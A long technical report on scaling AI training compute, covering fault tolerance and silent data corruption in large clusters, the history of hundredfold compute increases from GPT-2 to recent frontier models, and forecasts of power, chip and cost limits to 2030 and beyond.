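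The result is encouraging, but the largest runs are a long extrapolation from these tests. Each test run used about 9e21 FLOP, roughly 1/3,500 of the compute in the worked example. In the harshest test, replicas were absent for long periods but their number seldom changed, whereas on 100,000 chips with a failure every 18 minutes, a replica would drop out about every 54 steps. The full-size experiment also used a dense model, while the quality tests used mixtures of experts.

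### The unexplained failure rate

The 18-minute figure doesn't follow from the failure rate in the same paper. With 8 chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a run on those servers would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. An interruption every 18 minutes would require 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the paper's rate.

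| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Where the rate comes from | Time between interruptions with 100,000 chips | Effective training time: full restart | Effective training time: one replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Implied by the 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 3.8 | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 2.3 | Meta's run on 32,000 chips | 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the gap. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. The figure may come from older hardware. Kokolis and colleagues found 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day in the larger of their two A100 clusters, which would mean one failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. This match could be a coincidence. A new cluster may also fail more often than an established one. In the same A100 cluster, the monthly average failure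 rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day over the year.

At the lowest failure rate in the table, full restarts would achieve 80%, and restarting a single replica would raise that to 93%. The method therefore helps at every rate, but the claim that full restarts are unworkable with 100,000 chips depends on the higher failure rate.

### Other ways to avoid a full restart

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every batch complete by having other replicas take over a failed replica's work. The software divides each batch into as many portions as there are replicas and puts every portion on several replicas' lists, in different positions. Normally, each replica calculates only the first portion on its list. If a replica fails, another replica with the missing portion on its list calculates that portion too. The software reorders the lists so that no replica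 has to calculate more portions than necessary.

The gradient therefore contains the same data as if nothing had failed, whereas Meta's replicas continue with a smaller batch. But when one replica has to calculate two portions, all the others wait for it. The system also leaves broken replicas out until the next full restart, so the extra work grows as failures accumulate. Over time, each step takes two to three times as much computation as it would without failures.

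Lee and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every 5 minutes and full restarts lasting an hour. Training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would without failures. With the best version of ordinary replication, in which several replicas always calculate the same portion, it took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long. With checkpoints alone, training hardly progressed.

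The SPARe simulation did not include Meta's system. Meta's 80% means that training takes 1.25 times as long as it would without failures, so SPARe looks like a poor choice for 100,000 chips under Meta's assumptions. At 600,000 chips, Meta's design would also perform poorly, because a 3-minute stop every 5 minutes leaves at most 40% of the time for training. But the SPARe simulation assumes that the surviving replicas can regroup in a tenth of a second, while Meta's system needed a minute just to detect a failure. SPARe would lose much of its advantage if regrouping took minutes.

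Decoupled DiLoCo avoids most of these stops because its groups of chips don't wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a simulation in which 1.2 million chips each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. The system still used 88% of its capacity for useful work. But groups that return after a failure have outdated parameters, so the method changes the training itself as well as the recovery.

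Some network faults need not stop a run. *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites records from Alibaba in which network cards and optical parts caused 15.8% of training failures. Servers usually have several network cards, so the software described in the paper sends data through another card when one fails. This may be slower, but the job can continue at least until the next checkpoint. The software can safely resend data because the receiving chip doesn't use it until a separate message confirms that it is complete.

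These designs are hard to compare because their developers tested them under different conditions. *FailBench* (2026) reports that no published study had compared such methods across different types of training on the same cluster with the same failures. It proposes a common test for eight of the methods.

### Finding slow machines

A machine that slows down can be harder to find than one that stops, because it may not produce an error code. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which slow machines affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips. Those jobs took about 35% longer on average. Another study Lablup cites found delays in 42.5% of jobs but attributed most of them to unevenly divided work and software pauses, which replacing machines would not fix, rather than to faulty hardware.

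At Lablup's own site, operators did not measure the speed of each training step and noticed slow servers only by comparing jobs. Meta instead collects communication records from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds. When chips exchange data, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest, so the chip that spends the least time on exchanges is probably causing the delay.

If the job stops completely, Meta's software works out which exchanges are blocking the others, then which chips failed to join or finish those blocking exchanges. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 such stops in jobs with hundreds of chips. The software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. The analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even for 32,000 chips.

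Slow network links need a different response, since the chips themselves may be healthy. Ferrero and colleagues detect slow links by measuring the speed of ordinary training traffic, then recalculate the plan for exchanging data to work around them. Measuring adds less than 2% overhead, and switching plans took about 12 milliseconds on a prototype with 8 chips. Based on simulations, they estimate that this could make training on a damaged network up to five times faster.

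### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Training continues, and the error may spread into the parameters and cause a loss spike much like one caused by poor training settings. The error may also make the finished model slightly worse without anyone noticing.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated silent data corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks. Meta had six cases in 54 days of Llama training, or about one every nine days. In Meta's later run on 32,000 chips, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven of about 4,000 servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

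In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a model with 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the server that held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta also built a test that trains the same model on the same data several times, using only calculations that should give exactly the same result each time. If the saved models differ, the server has probably made an error. The test requires turning off some optimizations that make normal training fast.

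Watching the loss does not catch every error. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations while training two models with fewer than 140 million parameters. Most errors in the forward pass caused a visible jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the attention calculation's queries and keys, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage.

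Their software therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares the size of activations across replicas. It also scales up the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. In tests on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, these checks slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76% and kept the results close to those of an error-free run.

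*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeats the latest step when it finds one. The method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating a step helps if the error was a one-off, but a server that keeps making errors, like the seven in Meta's run, has to be removed.

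## How long past hundredfold increases took

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to figures that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. OpenAI took little more than a year to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would use about 2e27 FLOP, and no run that large was publicly known by December 2026.

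### Growth rates since 1959

If compute grows g times a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln(100) / ln(g) years. The table applies this to four published growth rates.

| Period and models | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2012, well-known AI systems | 1.4 times | 13 years |
| 2012 to 2017, largest runs | 11.5 times | 1.9 years |
| Since 2010, AI models in general | 4.4 times | 3.1 years |
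| Since 2020, leading language models | 5 times | 2.9 years |

The first two rates come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reports that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The other two come from Epoch AI, whose 90% confidence interval for compute growth in leading language models is 4 to 6 times a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between 2.6 and 3.3 years.

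Training compute grew so fast after 2012 partly because it started from almost nothing. AlexNet, the image-recognition model at the start of OpenAI's series, trained for five or six days on two gaming chips. OpenAI attributed most of the later growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Even in 2018, OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million.

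The series also ended with an unusual system. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go, used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves it out of its own trend because including it makes growth look faster before AlphaGo Zero's release and slower afterwards. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.5e23 FLOP, which is half of what GPT-3 used two and a half years later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of 2020 would have used several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

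CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted after GPT-3 that costs, chip supply and data traffic between processors would end the rate of compute growth OpenAI had described. It was right that this rate would not last. By its own figures, compute grew 600,000-fold between AlexNet and one of the largest models of 2020, or only five to six times a year. But CSET also expected AI developers to rely less on extra compute, and they have kept increasing it about fivefold a year.

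Epoch AI suggests the slowdown happened because runs above about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Below that scale, developers could increase compute quickly by adding chips to small groups.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured how much each of these contributed to growth among the largest models since 2018. The last column divides a hundredfold increase in the same proportions.

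| Source of growth | Growth per year | Contribution to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 6.5 times |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 4.5 times |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 3.4 times |

The three annual rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for training compute in the same analysis. Each rate comes from a different set of models because developers don't disclose the same details for every model. Better utilization may also account for a little of the growth. It rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 models.

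A single step can look quite different from the average. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. If it trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s at 30% MFU, that run lasted about 10 days. On these assumptions, GPT-4 used 2.5 times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast, for almost ten times as long, so the longer run contributed more than the extra and faster chips combined. OpenAI could not repeat this, because a run ten times longer again would have taken more than two and a half years.

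### The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and beyond

Release dates are easy to find, but they come later than the end of training because developers first test the model and prepare a product. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it seven months later.

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Time for a hundredfold increase at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | about 300 times | 15 months | 1.0 years |
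| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 70 times | 34 months | 3.0 years |
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 (February 2025) | about 22 times | 23 months | 2.9 years |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 24 times | 28 months | 3.4 years |

OpenAI could move quickly from GPT-2 to GPT-3 because GPT-2 used little compute for its time. More than a year before GPT-2, AlphaGo Zero had used roughly 150 times as much. GPT-3 therefore brought language models up to a scale that another kind of AI had already reached, and OpenAI did not have to wait for new chips.

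The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks shorter when measured by training dates. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, so training had ended by then, and GPT-4 finished training at least 27 months later. If the gap was 27 months, a hundredfold increase at that pace would take 2.4 years.

The next hundredfold increase, from GPT-4 to 2.1e27 FLOP, has taken longer. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, a developer would have finished training a model with that much compute around June 2025, or released one around January 2026. By early December 2026, nearly 45 months had passed since GPT-4's release and 52 months since its training ended.

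A shortage of computing capacity can explain the delay only up to late 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates the number of runs per month at 16-bit precision. At 20 runs a month, that site could have done a hundred times GPT-4's training compute in five months if its owner had used it for nothing else.

### Jones's forecast that GPT-3 would trigger much larger projects

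In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, the researcher Andy Jones predicted a much faster increase. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020), he argued that companies could already build a far more powerful system but had not realized it. He expected that within months GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

Jones's main argument was that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could easily afford a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3 if they expected a profit. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff, and that the larger project might cost $1 billion or more. Each of the three companies was spending around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology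 that Jones thought was much further from the market.

Jones was less sure about chips and networking. He estimated that $5 million worth of V100s could train GPT-3 in a year, and that these chips would make up about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data centre sales. A run a hundred times larger would therefore take about a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting one at the same time could exhaust the supply. He also thought that connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might require new algorithms, which could take more than a few months to test.

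Nine months later, no such project had appeared. Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that a hundredfold increase within 18 months now looked very unlikely. He still believed companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he had thought.

The table shows when three developers reached roughly the scale he had in mind. The compute figures are Epoch AI's.

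| Developer and model | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Months after Jones's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | about 70 | 25 to the end of training, 32 to release |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | about 160 | 40 |
| Meta, formerly Facebook, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 120 | 48 |

Jones was right that money would not be the obstacle. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and its cluster $800 million, both below Jones's figure of $1 billion.

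Google and Meta took longer than OpenAI, a much smaller company, and the best explanation is that they lacked conviction that scaling would work. A commenter on Jones's post argued that Google's research groups did not believe that scaling up a simple design would keep working. According to the commenter, Google Brain concentrated on products, while DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of an artificial brain one by one. DeepMind's later models fit this account. For example, Chinchilla, from 2022, used less than twice GPT-3's compute.

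Opinion outside OpenAI changed slowly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that many researchers first regarded GPT-3 as disappointing and wasteful. He adds that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and direct DeepMind to build Gemini. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra about a year after ChatGPT's launch. Google already had its own chips and had trained PaLM, but the speed still suggests that it could have moved earlier.

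OpenAI was already convinced of the value of scaling but still needed at least 27 months. Chips were scarce, and Gwern wrote in 2022 that many researchers had never managed to get an A100. The engineering was also difficult. Meta, for example, had to restart training of OPT-175B repeatedly. Even a company that was fully convinced in July 2020 would probably have needed a year or two.

### GPT-4.5's two-year project

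OpenAI's convention was to raise compute a hundredfold with each whole GPT number, as a member of the GPT-4.5 team explained in a conversation that Lockwood quotes in *GPT-4.5*. The half step to GPT-4.5 was therefore meant to be tenfold. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4.

OpenAI spent most of the project preparing for the final training run, which Epoch AI estimates lasted 90 to 165 days. ZenML, a machine-learning software company, says the project began about two years before that run, when OpenAI was expecting a new cluster. Deciphr AI's summary of the same conversation gives about two years for the planning, rehearsals and development together.

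The run also started slowly. One engineer recalled that the team's status page at first showed an expected completion time of around two years, which fell as they fixed problems. Much of the extra difficulty came from using several clusters, which OpenAI had not needed for GPT-4. The engineer thought the old system could barely have kept a run of this size going and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance.

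It is uncertain whether OpenAI achieved its tenfold increase. Epoch AI first estimated an increase of only three times GPT-4's compute, but its later estimate of the hardware implies 6 to 27 times. At 40% MFU, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have performed between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP in 90 to 165 days. If the true figure was ten times, OpenAI was on course for a hundredfold increase in just under four years.

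### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 with a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4 in time for its release in August 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a training run of that size would require about 800,000 H100s for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and by another estimate, 44% of its compute went to serving users.

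OpenAI's disclosures about its power use support You's figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At 1.42 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the other hardware, 0.6 GW would power about 420,000 H100s.

OpenAI had already managed to train GPT-4.5, so the shortage of chips does not explain why GPT-5 probably took less compute. Epoch AI attributes the drop mainly to better returns from post-training. In late 2024, developers found new ways to train models to reason through problems step by step. Tripling the compute for this kind of post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training still used so little.

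In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older forms of post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or expanded post-training on a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Either would have required many more experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt many tasks, which takes more time and more chips when the model is larger. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks, which take time to design.

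OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models had been outperforming its models at programming, and You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Waiting another year for more chips would have left competitors ahead for longer, so OpenAI expanded post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

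This explanation comes from outside OpenAI. It fits what the company did, but Epoch AI does not know the exact compute of either model. OpenAI may also have wanted GPT-5 to be cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives this reason less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one.

The saving was also temporary. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch AI cites, it equals pre-training compute in eight months. Tripling post-training then doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

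### The largest run and the best model

GPT-5 was an unusually clear case of a smaller run producing a better model, but not the only one. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used in the largest known run had grown about 24-fold over the same period. Growth in training compute would therefore seem to have almost stopped if measured only by the best-performing models.

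Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among these smaller models. According to correspondence quoted by Willison, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that it was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as Grok 3, which Epoch AI lists as the first model above 1e26 FLOP.

GPT-4.5, also released that month, already lagged competitors' models, Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. It was also expensive to use. Lockwood lists its price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so a large training run can produce a model that few customers want.

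Grok 4 was trained with more compute than any other known model in 2025, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the improved algorithms its rivals were developing.

### The largest run known by December 2026

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That list may be out of date, because it also has Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre, with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI's November 2026 figures rank Colossus 2 first, with 1.5 million.

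The figure for Grok 4 is also uncertain because it rests on Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch scaled up from Grok 3. To perform 5e26 FLOP in that many chip-hours, the chips would have needed an MFU of 57% at 16-bit precision. At a more typical 40%, the total would be 3.5e26 FLOP. The 5e26 figure is easier to explain if xAI did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic.

The main other candidate for the record is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first guessed about 1e27 FLOP based on Anthropic's total chip supply, then lowered the guess to about 5e26. A commenter on the essay defended the higher number. Both calculated how much computation Anthropic's hardware could have done in three months.

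| Assumption | Greenblatt's revised estimate | Commenter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A third of about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips | 300,000 Trainium 2 chips, or 200,000 H100s |
| Utilization of 8-bit peak speed | 30% | 40% |
| Length of run | 3 months | 3 months |
| Training compute | 5e26 FLOP | 1.3e27 FLOP |

Amazon designed the Trainium 2 chip. The 500,000 chips in Greenblatt's estimate were in Amazon's Rainier cluster for Anthropic in November 2025. Both estimates use about the same speed per chip. They differ because the commenter assumes 1.8 times as many chips and 1.3 times the utilization. Neither assumption is based on evidence about how Anthropic trained Mythos.

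The commenter also argued that Mythos was probably large enough to make good use of 1e27 FLOP. At 120 tokens per active parameter, that much compute would suit a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters. But Anthropic has not published the model's size, so this shows only that the higher estimate is plausible.

OpenAI may have reached a similar scale. *GPT-6*, a log of announcements on the website LifeArchitect, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training its next model at Abilene. The site had roughly 200 MW of capacity that month, enough for about 95,000 Blackwell chips at Meta's ratio of chips to power. At 40% MFU, they could perform about 7e26 FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI may have used only part of the site or added chips elsewhere, so this figure indicates what was possible and is not an estimate of GPT-6's training compute.

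Grok 4 therefore has the best-documented claim to the record, but Mythos may well have equalled or passed it. In 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. The commenter's figure would mean that Anthropic reached that scale earlier, while Greenblatt's would be consistent with the forecast.

The apparent pace of growth since GPT-4 also depends on which of these estimates is used. If Mythos used 1.3e27 FLOP, compute grew about 60-fold in the 37 months between the two models' announcements, and a hundredfold increase at that pace would take 3.4 years. If it used 5e26 FLOP, growth was slower, and a hundredfold increase would take about four and a half years.

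## Forecasting the next hundredfold increases

Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could complete a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's in about 39 days. A run a hundred times larger than that would take almost eleven years at the same site, so its timing depends on how quickly developers can obtain more chips, power and money.

### Two runs on the largest existing site

Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40% MFU, it can perform

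1.5 million × 9.89e14 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 5.1e25 FLOP per day

The table leaves out time lost to failures.

| | 100 times GPT-4 | 10,000 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2e27 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
| Time on one such site | 39 days | 3,900 days |
| H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days | about 580,000 | about 58 million |
| Sites of this size needed to finish in 100 days | 0.4 | 39 |

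The smaller run needs no new construction, but its developer could not use the site for anything else during that time. At $2 per H100-hour, that computing time is worth about $2.8 billion. The chips are in demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

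The larger run would need 58 million H100-equivalents, more than any developer has. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about a sixteenth of that number. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about $4 million, including its share of the building. Each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the full capacity would cost $1.3 trillion at current prices. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same capacity would cost about $260 billion four years later.

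### Whether 2e29 FLOP is feasible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade, which would mean runs of about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. It estimated the largest run each constraint on growth would allow.

| Constraint in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single location (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 |
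| Chips for one run (20 to 400 million H100-equivalents) | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Connections between sites (4 to 20 petabits per second) | 3e29 to 2e31 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible given all the constraints together. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

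The power estimate starts from the 27 MW needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

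To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of that 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run could use about 8 GW.

Developers could also pay for new power plants. Natural gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines typically take about ten years, so Epoch AI left such efforts out of its estimate.

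The bottlenecks for chips were high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year and chips to become 44% faster each year. In its median projection, a developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run.

Epoch AI also calculated that 2e29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about a third of the 58 million in the worked case. A longer run can explain most of the difference, because 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 290 days at 16-bit precision and 40% MFU.

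### Chip sales and construction since 2024

Chip sales have kept up with the 2024 projection. Multiplying Epoch AI's two growth rates gives a projected growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year in the computing power of new chips. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin.

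Power capacity is ahead of Epoch AI's projection. OpenAI had 1.9 GW across all its sites at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Some outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Their combined 10 to 12 GW would be at least a third of the 30 GW that Epoch AI had expected for all AI in the United States in 2030, although some of that capacity may be abroad.

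The assumed share of chips available for one run looks too optimistic. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI used 1.7 million, or about a tenth of those in operation, and Epoch AI estimates that only half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and development. If final training runs still took about a tenth of research and development computing, as in 2024, they accounted for about a twentieth of the company's total computing.

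Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching about 780 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, and one developer has a tenth of it. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take about a fifth of that developer's computing for a year, or a tenth with 8-bit arithmetic. These fractions are two to four times OpenAI's recent share, but they seem achievable for a company that made the run its priority.

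The harder condition to meet is that sales keep growing at that rate. Even with performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 1.7-fold a year. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, so at that pace it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2029.

Epoch AI deliberately left open whether anyone would pay. In 2024 it suggested that a model such as GPT-5 might persuade investors if it earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Revenue has since grown faster than that. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But nobody has yet shown that revenue can support spending of several trillion dollars a year.

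### How longer lead times could slow growth

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would grow more slowly even if money and materials were available. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold expansion would earn, and they could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if they overestimate it. So they are more likely to pay for a smaller expansion, perhaps tenfold, and see how its products sell before paying for the next. These waits get longer as projects grow. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that lead times increase by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

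They applied this to OpenAI, which they estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The delay adds up to five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because each expansion has to wait for the one before. As a simplified calculation, suppose OpenAI multiplies its compute by 2.2 at each step and the first step takes a year. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2 is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each step takes 0.34 years longer than the previous one. Reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps, which last 9.3 years in total instead of the 5.3 years they would take if every step lasted one year.

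The result is sensitive to how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase in compute, and Edelman and Ho are not entirely consistent about this number. Their projection uses one year, but near the end of their article they write that lead times might increase by only "4 months instead of 8 months". The table applies the simplified calculation to all of these values, starting in mid-2025.

| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Date of a trillion-dollar cluster |
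|---|---|
| None | around 2030 |
| 4 months | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2033 or 2034 |
| 1 year | around 2035 |

The forecast is for compute stock, so a developer can still increase its training compute for a while by giving its largest run a bigger share of that stock. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one or two years. Raising a final run's share from a twentieth of the year's computing to half would increase training compute tenfold, which is 1.4 years of growth at that rate and consistent with their estimate. A developer can do this only once, and it would have far less compute left for experiments and customers.

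The stock's growth has not slowed so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, whereas Edelman and Ho had measured growth of 2.2 times. This is weak evidence against their model, which predicts only a small delay at first. In the simplified calculation, the second step takes 16 months instead of 12.

### Ways around the delay

Developers may be able to build faster. Edelman and Ho mention Colossus as the main counterexample to their estimates, and Hyperion may be another. In 2025 they expected Hyperion to exceed 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November 2026 forecast is that it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The two forecasts use different measures, but the site appears to be well ahead of the earlier schedule.

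A company could also apply for permits before it has funding. This could save years on projects that need a full federal environmental review, which took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho add that a government willing to spend heavily could shorten the schedule further.

Automation might help too, if robots speed up construction or AI systems improve project designs. Edelman and Ho consider this very speculative. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product, for instance from benchmarks that track economic value more closely. That would weaken the argument, which starts from the assumption that they wait. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though possibly a smaller one than they projected.

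The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the total.

This room for growth is limited. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a later finding that the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to increase its spending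 about 2.7-fold every year.

### Nesov's projections to 2031

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov worked out what these limits might mean for individual training runs. He calculated that the raw computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system built in 2028 would cost $140 billion and one built in 2030 would cost $770 billion. He thought the first was just about plausible, but the second was implausible unless AI had become far more useful by then.

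Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which he estimated rises 1.4-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take almost 14 years. By his calculation, training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter on the essay considered this too pessimistic, arguing that chip factories would probably keep expanding and that chip designers' profit margins would shrink as demand slowed. The commenter suggested 1.56-fold growth per year, at which a hundredfold increase takes a little over ten years. Nesov replied that removing the avoidable margins would cut costs by at most 60%. This one-time reduction would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

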